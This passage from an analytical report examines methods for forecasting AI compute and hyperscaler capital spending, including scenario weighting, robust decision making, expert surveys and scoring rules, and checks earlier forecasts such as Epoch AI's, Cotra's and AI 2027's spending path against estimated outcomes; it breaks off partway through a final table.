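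Publishers also choose scenarios for reasons other than likelihood. The European think tank CFG built its scenarios for advanced AI from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. CFG reduced the 512 possible combinations of answers to about ten typical scenarios. It dropped some combinations as inconsistent or implausible. It also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, which CFG says it did because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. A global economic crisis is not among the nine questions, although CFG notes that one would make it harder for AI developers to raise money. The number of scenarios with a funding crisis therefore can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

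Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection is stronger for 2040 than for 2027. Large companies announce budgets a year ahead, and a forecaster can count how often their actual spending has been close to those budgets. Spending in 2040 depends on whether investors stay confident and whether governments restrict construction, and there is no set of similar cases to count. People also react to forecasts. If lenders believed a forecast of a crash in 2029, they might withdraw early and cause one in 2028.

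Probabilities can be meaningful even without frequencies, because they can also express how strongly a forecaster believes something. Readers can check a forecaster's probabilities against outcomes across many questions, even if each concerns a single event. But two careful forecasters may study the same four years of capex and give very different probabilities for 2040, and readers can't tell from those data which of them is right.

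Detailed scenarios can also make people overconfident. Each detail added to a story can only make it less probable, yet most people find a detailed story easier to believe. Epoch AI's high case, for example, needs eager investors, quick permits and fast construction all at once. Focusing on that story also makes it harder to imagine other routes to a $1 trillion cluster, such as a government program or a steep rise in chip prices. Readers may then overestimate the chance of this scenario and underestimate the chance of such a cluster by any route. It probably helps to estimate the chance of each spending range before listing the ways spending could get there.

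As a compromise, Van Vuuren and colleagues gave probabilities within each scenario but none to the scenarios themselves. They ran an energy model 750 times, drawing its inputs from ranges that suited each scenario. In a rapidly globalizing world, for instance, the plausible range for economic growth is narrower than across all possible worlds. Without climate policy, total emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. Epoch AI's 80 percent intervals also apply only within a scenario, so they leave out the largest uncertainty in compute spending, which is investment.

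### Why it worked for population

For decades, the United Nations published high and low population projections without giving their probabilities. These projections assumed that women everywhere would have half a child more, or half a child fewer, than in the medium projection. It was hard to believe that every country would depart from the medium path in the same direction for a century. In the 2010s, the UN began to give probabilities, in the form of prediction intervals based on a statistical model of how birth rates fall.

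The model could use records from about 200 countries since 1950. Birth rates had already fallen and leveled off in many of them, so demographers could use those countries to estimate the later stages for countries where the fall had only begun. Forecasters of AI compute spending have no comparable earlier cases, only a few dissimilar investment booms.

### Decisions that need few probabilities

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, recommend starting from the decision instead of the forecast under "deep uncertainty", where people do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. They argue that experts' probabilities may then describe the world poorly, and that decision-makers tend to believe whichever probabilities fit their existing priorities. For AI spending,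 a chipmaker and a critic of data centers could each find an expert's probability distribution that supported their position.

Their alternative, robust decision making, looks for choices that do reasonably well across many futures. An analyst would apply it roughly as follows:

1. List the choices that are available.
2. Simulate thousands of plausible futures and record how each choice performs in each one.
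3. Find the futures in which a promising choice does badly, and look for cheap ways to hedge against them.
4. Calculate how likely those futures would have to be to justify a different choice.

Suppose a power company must decide how much capacity to build for data centers that may need 1, 2 or 3 gigawatts by 2032. Each idle gigawatt costs it $2 billion, and each gigawatt of unmet demand costs $3 billion in lost profit. It could also build 1 gigawatt now and prepare the site for two more. Preparing the site costs $0.5 billion, and each gigawatt it adds later costs an extra $1 billion. The table gives the company's losses in billions of dollars.

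| Plan | Bust (1 GW needed) | Flat (2 GW) | Boom (3 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1 GW | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Build 1 GW and prepare for more | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Build 3 GW | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Preparing the site for more capacity is not the best plan in either a bust or a boom, but it is not a disaster in any of the three futures. The company should build 3 gigawatts at once only if a boom has more than a 44 percent chance, and 1 gigawatt without preparing the site only if a bust has more than an 83 percent chance, assuming the remaining probability is split evenly between the other two futures. The plan is the same whether the chance of a boom is 10 or 40 percent, so the company does not have to settle which is right.

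An analyst can also use simulated paths from a time-series model to test a plan. Lempert and colleagues point out that thousands of random cases can be sorted into those where a plan succeeds and those where it fails, instead of being reported as a distribution. A utility could do this with the random walk's 10,000 paths for hyperscaler capex to see which kinds of path would leave its plant idle.

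The method works well only if there is a way to hedge. If the power company had to order all its turbines at once, it could no longer prepare for more and add capacity later. It would have to choose between 1 and 3 gigawatts. With the same even split, the better choice changes when the chance of a boom passes 20 percent, so it would matter a great deal whether that chance is 10 or 40 percent. Lempert and colleagues accept that ordinary probabilities are probably more useful when there are few opportunities to hedge.

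Judgement also enters through the choice of futures to simulate. A plan can look robust simply because nobody simulated a bust.

### Probabilities inferred from investment

Wachter and Wachter compensate for the short spending record by inferring a 2.7-fold rise in productivity from capex and building on that estimate. In their model, the amount of AI capital worth owning rises in proportion to its productivity, so a surge in investment implies a jump in expected productivity.

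They assume that AI capital lasts four years. The $155 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2022 would then maintain a stock of $620 billion. If productivity rises by a factor X, companies have to enlarge the stock by the same factor and also replace a quarter of it each year. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, total investment in billions of dollars is

620 × (0.25 + (X − 1) + 0.75X)

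The 0.25 is the first year's replacement of the old stock, X − 1 is the expansion, and 0.75X is three years of replacing the larger stock. Wachter and Wachter's spending figures for those years total $2,452 billion, which gives an X of about 2.7.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as AI capital. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and the other half has continued unchanged, the formula gives a factor of about 4.4 instead of 2.7. Wachter and Wachter also apply the formula to each company separately and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast or an estimate when they published in June 2026.

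They call this jump in productivity a boom, and assume a 50 percent chance of another one of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. This gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Additional booms | Probability | Yearly investment once the booms are over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25 percent | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50 percent | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25 percent | $3,192 billion |

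In the simplest version of the model, investment is $1.7 trillion in 2028 in all three scenarios, because companies prepare for a possible boom before they know whether it will come. In 2029, investment drops to $741 billion if there is no boom and rises to $5.8 trillion, about a sixth of US GDP, if there is one. Real companies could not build that fast, so Wachter and Wachter also calculate smoother paths in which companies close only a third of the gap to their desired capital each year. After 2030, the chance of further booms is much lower, and companies mostly replace the capital they have.

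The first scenario's name, "moderate," is misleading about spending, because investment would be $441 billion a year, 60 percent below the authors' estimate for 2027. The model therefore gives a one in four chance of a severe fall in spending, an outcome that Epoch AI's and McKinsey's scenarios leave out. In the transformative scenario, investment is only 9 percent above the 2027 estimate.

The probabilities come from an assumption, not from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, measured by its variance p(1 − p), is greatest when its probability p is one half. This is a reasonable way to show what follows from knowing nothing, but it is not evidence that the chance is 50 percent.

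A forecaster who knows nothing could just as well give a 50 percent chance to at least one boom over the two years, which implies a 29 percent chance each year, or treat the three scenarios as equally likely.

Wachter and Wachter support their choice by citing the wide spread of forecasts on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. In March 2026, its users' median date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, was around 2028, and they gave a 75 percent chance of its arriving by 2031. These figures imply that if it has not arrived by 2028, it has about an even chance of arriving in the next three years, or 21 percent a year. A forecaster who used this rate for productivity booms would get very different probabilities, although general intelligence is not the same as a productivity boom.

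| Assumption | Chance of 0, 1 and 2 additional booms | Average yearly investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent each year (Wachter and Wachter) | 25, 50 and 25 percent | $1.5 trillion |
| 50 percent chance of at least one in two years | 50, 41 and 9 percent | $1.0 trillion |
| 21 percent each year, from the Metaculus dates | 63, 33 and 4 percent | $0.8 trillion |
| Three scenarios equally likely | 33, 33 and 33 percent | $1.6 trillion |

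The Metaculus dates are not a firm basis either. The median had moved from about 2060 to 2028 in only four years.

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the probability of an AI boom from share prices. They estimate that investors expect American shares to return about 8 percent a year after inflation. Dividends provide only about 1 percent, so the other 7 percent has to come from growth. A 4 percent yearly chance of a 2.7-fold boom gives average growth of about 7 percent, so they adopt 4 percent. This method at least uses market data, but it attributes all expected dividend growth across the stock market to AI booms. If 2 of the 7 points came from ordinary growth, the yearly chance would be about 3 percent.

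The three scenarios also leave out some low and high outcomes. Wachter and Wachter recognize that the present boom could be a bubble, in which case the first jump in productivity never happened, but none of their probabilities covers this case, and spending could then fall well below $441 billion. At the high end, they calculate that the future AI Dario Amodei describes would require about three additional booms, one more than the model allows by 2030.

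### Averaging two growth rates

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used their own judgement to set a growth rate in a simulation. The simulation forecasts how many models will exceed regulators' compute thresholds, which depends partly on how fast the total compute used for AI grows. Total compute for training notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while growth in all AI compute was 3.4-fold a year in a forecast written for the AI 2027 scenario project. Kumar and Manning gave the forecast three times as much weight because its analysis was more detailed, arrived at 4.1-fold growth, and then added a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5.

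They describe the weights as subjective and publish results for several other weightings. With their preferred weights, the median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 148. The median falls to 64 if the historical growth rate has a tenth of the weight and rises to 101 if it has half. Both medians are well inside the 90 percent interval, so the choice of weights is not the largest source of uncertainty in their forecast.

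But averaging two growth rates is different from being unsure which one is right. Over four years, 3.4-fold annual growth multiplies compute by 134, and 6.3-fold annual growth multiplies it by 1,575. A forecaster who gives the lower rate a 75 percent probability and the higher rate 25 percent should expect compute to grow about 1,575-fold one time in four. In Kumar and Manning's simulation, 6.3 is more than four standard deviations above the average growth rate of 4.1, so almost no run would come near it. If each run kept the same growth rate throughout, 90 percent of runs would multiply compute by between 119 and 599.

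This probably matters less for counting models than for forecasting spending, because the count rises much more slowly than total compute. Epoch AI's 2022 simulation avoided the problem by drawing a separate slowdown date for each path.

Kumar and Manning also warn that the historical data often gave them only six points from which to set their ranges.

### Asking people for conditional forecasts

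Forecasters can ask a panel for the weights instead of choosing them themselves. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey, a Forecasting Research Institute project, took about eight hours to complete.

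Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI's abilities by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast GDP growth and other outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario had occurred.

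| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6 percent | 47.4 percent | 14.0 percent |
| Superforecasters | 45.0 percent | 42.4 percent | 12.6 percent |
| Public | 40.8 percent | 41.0 percent | 18.1 percent |

The median economist expected yearly GDP growth of 2.5 percent in the late 2040s overall, and 3.5 percent if progress is rapid. The AI professionals expected 3.0 and 5.3 percent. If growth changed steadily between 2030 and 2050, the rapid scenario would make US output in 2050 about 25 percent larger under the economists' forecasts and about 50 percent larger under the AI professionals'. Any ceiling set as a fixed share of GDP would rise in dollars by the same percentage.

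By separating the questions, Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they differed on how much very capable AI would change it, rather than on how soon such AI would arrive. If the same is true of compute spending, experts who agreed on the probability of each scenario could still disagree widely about spending within it.

The range also depends on how the answers are combined. For growth in the late 2020s under rapid progress, the median of the economists' 10th percentiles is 1.2 percent and the median of their 90th percentiles is 5.5 percent. Averaging their whole distributions instead gives a range of 1.2 to 6.4 percent, which is wider because it includes disagreement between economists as well as each one's uncertainty. Karger and colleagues use the medians for their main results and cite evidence that this may be more accurate.

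Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference, but people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may differ from others in ways that no adjustment can correct. Prizes went to the participants who gave the best written reasons, because forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet. This may have encouraged careful thought, but it rewards persuasive arguments whether or not they turn out to be right.

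The way a question divides the possible outcomes can also affect the answers. When people assign probabilities to several ranges, they tend to start from equal shares, so splitting one range in two can raise its total probability. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking climate specialists to compare two ranges of emissions at a time and judge how much more likely one was than the other. Six ranges make 15 pairs, more than needed to work out the probabilities, so the researchers could also check each person's answers for consistency. Of the 44 participants, they removed six whose answers were unusually inconsistent, and still found wide differences among the rest.

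A panel on compute spending could use the same method. The organizers might ask panelists whether hyperscaler capex in 2030 is more likely to be $1 trillion to $2 trillion or $2 trillion to $4 trillion, and how much more likely. They should avoid showing existing projections alongside the questions. Ho and colleagues displayed published emissions scenarios on every page, which may have pulled the answers toward those scenarios.

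### Combining scenarios into one distribution

Once a forecaster has a weight for each scenario and a spread of outcomes within it, combining them is simple. To get the chance that spending exceeds some amount, the forecaster multiplies the chance within each scenario by that scenario's weight and adds the results.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the five hyperscalers' capex in 2031 using three scenarios with levels close to Wachter and Wachter's. Median spending is $0.4 trillion in a bust (25 percent weight), $1.2 trillion in a plateau (50 percent) and $3.6 trillion in a boom (25 percent). Within each scenario, the natural logarithm of spending follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4, so spending has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of about 1.7 of that scenario's median.

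Capex above $5 trillion has about a 21 percent chance in the boom and almost none in the other two scenarios. The boom itself has a 25 percent chance, so the overall chance of capex above $5 trillion is about 5 percent. The same calculation for other amounts gives a median of $1.2 trillion and a 95 percent interval of $0.24 trillion to $6.0 trillion. This interval is much narrower than the random walk's for 2030, which reached $58 trillion, but only because the forecaster has decided in advance which levels of spending are plausible.

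The next table keeps the bust's weight at 25 percent and moves weight between the plateau and the boom. The last row uses the original weights but raises the boom's standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Weight on bust, plateau and boom | Median ($ trillion) | Average ($ trillion) | 95th percentile ($ trillion) | Chance above $5 trillion | Chance above $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 65 and 10 percent | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2 percent | 0.05 percent |
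| 25, 50 and 25 percent | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5 percent | 0.13 percent |
| 25, 35 and 40 percent | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 8 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 25, 50 and 25 percent, wider boom | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 7 percent | 1.1 percent |

Raising the weight on the boom scenario from 10 to 40 percent increases median spending by less than half but quadruples the chance of spending above $5 trillion, from 2 to 8 percent. All three weightings are defensible, so that difference reflects the choice of weighting rather than evidence about future spending.

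At very high spending levels, the spread of outcomes within a scenario affects the probability more than the scenario's weight does. Using the wider spread for the boom scenario makes spending above $10 trillion about eight times as likely, while quadrupling the scenario's weight makes it only four times as likely. The spread and the weight are both guesses, but forecasters usually explain their weights and say much less about their spreads.

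Leaving out a scenario can have just as large an effect. Adding a fourth scenario with a median of $10 trillion and a weight of only 2 percent raises the chance of spending above $10 trillion from about 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent.

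## How have earlier projections turned out?

The weights and spreads in such a mixture are guesses, so earlier guesses about AI compute are worth checking against what happened. Few are old enough to check, and most of the outcomes are known only from estimates.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest test of probabilistic forecasts is coverage, the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome. It takes roughly 30 independent forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose 80 percent intervals contain the outcome 80 percent of the time from one whose intervals contain it only 60 percent of the time.

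Coverage alone rewards vagueness. If a forecaster fits the random walk to the five hyperscalers' totals for 2022 to 2024 and estimates everything from them, the 95 percent interval for 2025 runs from $2 billion to $36 trillion. The actual $381 billion is inside, but so is nearly everything else. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem, because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. One such rule for a 95 percent interval is

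score = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Lower scores are better. The 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the probability that the forecast gives to values outside the interval. With dollar amounts measured in orders of magnitude, the interval above scores 4.2, and an interval of $200 billion to $600 billion would have scored 0.5.

Scenarios without probabilities can't be scored like this. Readers can only check whether the outcome fell between the lowest and highest scenarios, and a publisher can always pass that test by spreading them further apart. For example, Epoch AI's 2025 scenarios project about 10, 30 or 80 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If the count turns out to be 12, it will fall within that range, but readers still won't know whether the middle scenario was a poor forecast.

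### Six long-range forecasts

The table compares six forecasts with what has happened since. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) and Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concern how long very fast growth could last. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected the spending that underlies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The others are Cotra's 2020 projection, Epoch AI's 2022 simulation, and Cottier and colleagues' fitted trend.

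Every outcome in the table is an estimate. Several depend on outside estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

| Forecaster and date | Method | Forecast | Outcome (estimated) | Source of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, July 2018 | Trend extrapolated to a spending limit | Training compute can keep doubling every 3.5 months for at most 3.5 to 10 years | Growth was slower, with a doubling every five to six months | Epoch AI |
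| Cotra, 2020 | Judgement | The costliest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion in 2020 dollars | About $0.4 billion in hardware value used up, or $3 billion to buy the cluster | Calculated from Grok 4's compute and Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3's cluster |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | Trend extrapolated to show that it must break | On trend, the largest run costs more than US GDP between June 2026 and May 2027 | About $0.7 billion in June 2026 | Cottier and colleagues' trend |
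| Epoch AI, 2022 | Simulation | The largest model of 2025 takes 10^25.33 to 10^26.14 FLOP | Below 10^26 in January, about 5 × 10^26 by July | Epoch AI; outside estimates of Grok 4 |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Fitted trend | The costliest run exceeds $1 billion by the start of 2027 | Not yet due; about $0.45 billion in July 2025 | Calculated from Grok 4's compute |
| Dean, April 2025 | Model of chip supply | $600 billion of AI data-center spending in 2026 | About $1 trillion | Goldman Sachs |

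### Growth that could not last

Carey started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every three and a half months. The price of computing was falling much more slowly, so the cost of the largest experiment would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that the largest experiment so far, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. At that pace, an experiment would cost $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, within four and a half years, and 1 percent of US GDP within six. Specialized chips might let the trend continue for another three or four years, which gives the upper limit of ten years.

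Carey called these figures upper bounds, and growth slowed well before reaching them, though not for lack of money. On Carey's path, the largest experiment would have cost $20 billion by early 2023. The hardware for GPT-4, released that March, cost about $800 million to buy. Judging by Epoch AI's larger sample of models, the original trend was probably never quite so fast.

Carey's essay also records a bolder prediction by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years using only proven hardware technologies. If it had, the largest training run in mid-2023 would have used more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP. No known model had been trained with as much as 10^26 FLOP by then, so the prediction was at least 200 times too high.

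Lohn and Musser used a similar extrapolation to argue that the trend had to break. If the price of computing stayed the same, the cost of the largest training run would pass US GDP in June 2026. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. The delay is so short because compute was growing more than tenfold a year on this trend, which would use up even a large saving within months.

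Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the trend in compute growth would break, and noticed that it might already have broken, because GPT-3 and the models after it fell below the trend line. They were less accurate in expecting future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, since developers continued to increase the compute of frontier models four- to fivefold a year.

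Another calculation in the CSET report came much closer than the trend line. Lohn and Musser estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4, 100 times the size of GPT-3, would cost about $200 million. They based this on published equations that relate model size to compute. The trend line implies about $9 billion for March 2023, and the real GPT-4 used up an estimated $40 million in hardware value. The hypothetical model was probably not the same size as the real one, so some of this success was luck.

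### The costliest training run

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high by a factor of between 1.4 and 3, judged against the estimated cost of the computing for Grok 4. That computing would have used up about $450 million in hardware value at early-2025 prices, or roughly $360 million in 2020 dollars. At cloud rental rates, it would have cost about twice as much. Cotra was forecasting the cost of computing, so these figures are a better comparison than the purchase price of a cluster, which would make the forecast look too low. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster behind Grok-3, Grok 4's predecessor, cost $4 billion, or about $3.2 billion in 2020 dollars.

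The compute implied by Cotra's forecast was more accurate than the spending forecast. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26, very close to the estimate for Grok 4. Cotra overestimated spending and underestimated operations per dollar, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had a shorter horizon and did worse. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 passed that in March 2023, even counting only the hardware value used up. Cottier and colleagues' trend gives about $190 million for the end of 2024.

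That trend reaches $1 billion around the start of 2027, which is only weeks away. It gives about $310 million for July 2025, and Grok 4 probably cost somewhat more than that. From Grok 4's level, costs would have to grow only about 1.7-fold a year to reach $1 billion on time. The forecast is therefore likely to come true, though perhaps nobody outside the companies will be able to confirm it. Kaplan's remarks about how little compute most recent Claude models took suggest that some leading developers may not have followed the trend.

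In 2023 Epoch AI projected that the cost of the most expensive training run would reach $233 billion in 2032, with a 90 percent interval of 2031 to 2036 for the date. The early part of this projection can already be checked. It starts from Google's June 2022 model Minerva, which cost an estimated $3.27 million, and reaches about $8 million by GPT-4's release. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost five times that. They also estimate that costs grow 2.4-fold a year, while the projection uses a rate of about threefold. The projection therefore started too low and probably rises too steeply, but these errors could offset each other and leave it right in 2032.

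### The range for 2025

Only one of the six forecasts gave a probability range that can now be checked. Epoch AI's 2022 simulation, in which growth slows at a random date on each simulated path, had a median of 10^25.90 FLOP for the largest model in 2025 and an upper limit of 10^26.14, or about 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4's estimated compute is 3.6 times that limit.

Whether this counts as a miss depends on which point in 2025 the projection refers to. Epoch AI's database had no model above 10^26 FLOP until Grok-3 came out in February 2025, so at the start of the year the largest model was below the upper limit and probably inside the range. Compute doubles about every six months early in the simulation, so the upper limit would have risen to about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP by July. Grok 4 would still exceed it, but by less than a factor of two.

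If the published range is a 95 percent interval, it scores 0.8 when the outcome falls inside it and 23 when the outcome is Grok 4 (lower is better). The forecast therefore looks excellent or terrible depending on the date chosen for scoring it, which Epoch AI did not have to specify in 2022. Forecasters could prevent this by stating in advance the date and database that will be used to score the forecast.

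The range was also narrow for a three-year forecast, with a high end only 6.5 times the low end. Adding yearly shocks would have widened it by about half, probably enough to include Grok 4 on the July reading but not on the January one.

### AI 2027's spending path

Dean projected worldwide spending on AI data centers at $110 billion in 2023, $270 billion in 2024, $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will reach about $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in total since 2022, which leaves about $800 billion for 2023 to 2025. Dean's projections for those three years were close, totaling $780 billion, but the 2026 projection is about 40 percent below Goldman Sachs's estimate, which reaches $1 trillion a year earlier than Dean projected.

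The definitions differ, since Goldman Sachs counts only spending above the 2022 level. Prices may also explain some of the gap. Dean expected the cost of a unit of computing to fall by a fifth in 2026, but a shortage of memory chips has made hardware more expensive.

AI 2027 projected too little spending, even though it is known as an aggressive scenario. Dean described the spending projection as an informed forecast that was relatively independent of the story about AI taking over research. The forecast of the largest training run depended more on that story and was too high. In the scenario, a model trained between October 2024 and May 2025 takes 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4.

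### Epoch AI's backtest

Epoch AI also tested its 2025 method on past data. It forecast how many new models would exceed four high compute thresholds in 2024, first using only models published up to 2022, then only those published up to 2019. The two-year forecasts were off by an average of 5 models, and the five-year forecasts by 8.5. Epoch AI takes this as some assurance that its projections to 2030 are roughly right.

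The errors are hard to judge without the actual counts, since an error of 5 matters much more if the true count is 6 than if it is 60. The database contains only 44 notable models of all sizes from 2023 with known training compute, so the counts above the highest thresholds were probably small, and an error of 8.5 was probably large relative to them. The eight comparisons also share one outcome year, and their counts overlap because any model above the highest threshold is also above the other three.

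The researchers tested forecasts of the number of AI models, not of spending. They measured only average errors and did not check how often their 80 percent intervals contained the actual number.

### Forecasts one year ahead

Year-ahead spending forecasts are easier to check because companies report what they spend. The table compares several forecasts of 2026 hyperscaler capex with the about $800 billion that company guidance and analysts' estimates now imply. The random-walk forecast is a reconstruction fitted to the 2022–2025 totals in Wachter and Wachter's series.

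| Forecast for 2026 | Date | $ billion | Below $800 billion by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | October 2025 | 465 | 42 percent |
| Analysts' consensus | December 2025 | 527 | 34 percent |
| Random walk, median | End of 2025 | 514 | 36 percent |
| Companies' plans | Early 2026 | 660 to 690 | 14 to 18 percent |
| Epoch AI's quarterly trend | February 2026 | 770 | 4 percent |

The analysts' consensus estimates come from Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). At the start of both 2024 and 2025, they implied that capex would grow about 20 percent that year, but it grew more than 50 percent both times. The December estimate for 2026 implied growth of about 27 percent over Vanguard's figure for 2025, but actual growth is likely to be about 90 percent.

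In late 2025, according to Goldman Sachs, analysts expected year-over-year growth in spending to fall from 75 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 percent by the end of 2026. Growth had not slowed by the third quarter of 2026, when it was 84 percent for the four largest spenders, by Fitzgerald's count.

Analysts have since raised their estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183 percent across the five companies, compared with an average upward revision of 33 percent over the past decade, according to a Barron's analysis carried by Mint. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. If analysts used all the available information, their next revision would be as likely to be down as up. A long series of increases suggests that they adjusted too slowly.

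Earlier projections were too low partly because companies' own guidance was cautious. FactSet (2026) finds that analysts' estimates stay close to company guidance and rise when it does, while the expected peak in growth keeps moving later. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) put companies' early plans at $660 billion to $690 billion. Microsoft accounts for the largest part of the increase since then. Futurum had it on course to spend $120 billion or more, and it now expects to spend $170 billion.

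Epoch AI did better by extending the exponential curve. In February, it noted that company statements and analysts both pointed to slower growth than its $770 billion projection implied. Its trend put first-quarter spending at $155.1 billion, and the companies actually spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The trend also implies $333 billion for the first half, almost the same as the $330 billion that Mint reports. Spending then rose above the trend, and the five companies' latest quarterly total of about $230 billion exceeds it by about 13 percent.

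The score could still change a little, because the year isn't over and Epoch AI adds finance leases that some companies leave out of their own figures. Microsoft's change in lease accounting took $15 billion out of its forecast, so forecasts made before July should be compared with a total that includes that money.

The random walk did no better than the analysts. Its 95 percent interval contained the outcome but ran from $120 billion to $2.2 trillion. Its median was poor because its data included the flat year of 2023, which Epoch AI's quarterly fit mostly leaves out. Epoch AI's starting point worked well for forecasting 2026, though the data available at the time could not have proved that it would.

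### When spending overtook cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated that the five hyperscalers' capex would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter, and it did. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing figures from the Financial Times, puts the combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at minus $45.2 billion for the quarter. Microsoft's was plus $18.6 billion, so the four companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by about $27 billion. Oracle's capex had overtaken its operating cash flow earlier.

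The dates for individual companies were less accurate. Epoch AI's trends put Alphabet's crossing in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027, but both crossed in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's result included a European fine and a large inventory bill, according to Fitzgerald, so its crossing may not last. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the past 12 months was still positive, at $62 billion, but 70 percent lower than a year earlier.

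The forecast was fairly easy because it was made only two quarters ahead. It also succeeded partly because errors for individual companies offset each other, which is a reason to trust the combined trend more than any single company's.

### Revisions in both directions

For most of 2026, forecasters revised their figures upward. In May, TrendForce raised its estimate of growth at nine large cloud companies from 61 to 79 percent, as Evertiq reported. That added about $80 billion to the forecast for the year. Dell'Oro Group nearly doubled its figure for 2030.

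EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that in November the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips by 28 percent for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40 percent for 2030, to $923 billion. These cuts imply earlier forecasts of about $1.05 trillion and $1.54 trillion. Expected growth from 2028 to 2030 fell from about 21 percent a year to 10 percent.

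SemiAnalysis cut its forecast mainly because the leading AI developers added new subscription revenue more slowly in the third quarter and investors became less willing to finance data centers, especially those without a hyperscaler behind them. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity mattered less. The cut was largest for Nvidia, which sells more to small cloud companies with weaker finances. EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast for Nvidia's 2030 AI chip revenue by 66 percent. SemiAnalysis did not change its forecast for Amazon's Trainium chips in 2027 and 2028.

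SemiAnalysis counts only chips and Dell'Oro counts whole data centers, so their forecasts for 2030 aren't directly comparable. Still, within the same year, one specialist nearly doubled a 2030 figure and another cut one by 40 percent, though both had good information about the industry. Neither earlier figure can have deserved much confidence, and a range of 20 or 30 percent around either would have been far too narrow. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario for US data centers also moved up and then down during 2026.

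None of these revisions can be checked yet. SemiAnalysis may have noticed the start of a slowdown, or it may be underestimating spending, as analysts did in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The companies still plan to spend more in 2027.

### Which approach does better?

There are too few cases to rank the probabilistic and scenario-based approaches. Among the long-range forecasts, only Epoch AI's simulation and the superforecasters' answers gave probabilities for dates that have passed. The main scenario sets for compute spending end in 2030 or later, so nobody can yet check whether the outcome fell within their range.

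The cases are also far from independent. Carey extrapolated the same OpenAI trend as Lohn and Musser. The outcomes for Cotra, the 2022 simulation, and Cottier and colleagues all depend on outside estimates of Grok 4's compute. If it really took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the simulation would be nearly right, Cotra's spending forecast would be about seven times too high by the lower measure, and the trend from Cottier and colleagues would be behind schedule.

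One pattern is fairly clear: since 2023, forecasters who expected spending growth to slow within a year have been wrong. But that is mostly a fact about the boom. A simple rule shows how much depends on the year chosen. Suppose a forecaster had always assumed that the hyperscalers' capex would grow at the same rate as the year before, using Wachter and Wachter's totals:

| Year | Actual ($ billion) | Last year's growth repeated | Growth of 20 percent, as analysts expected |
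|---|---|---|---|
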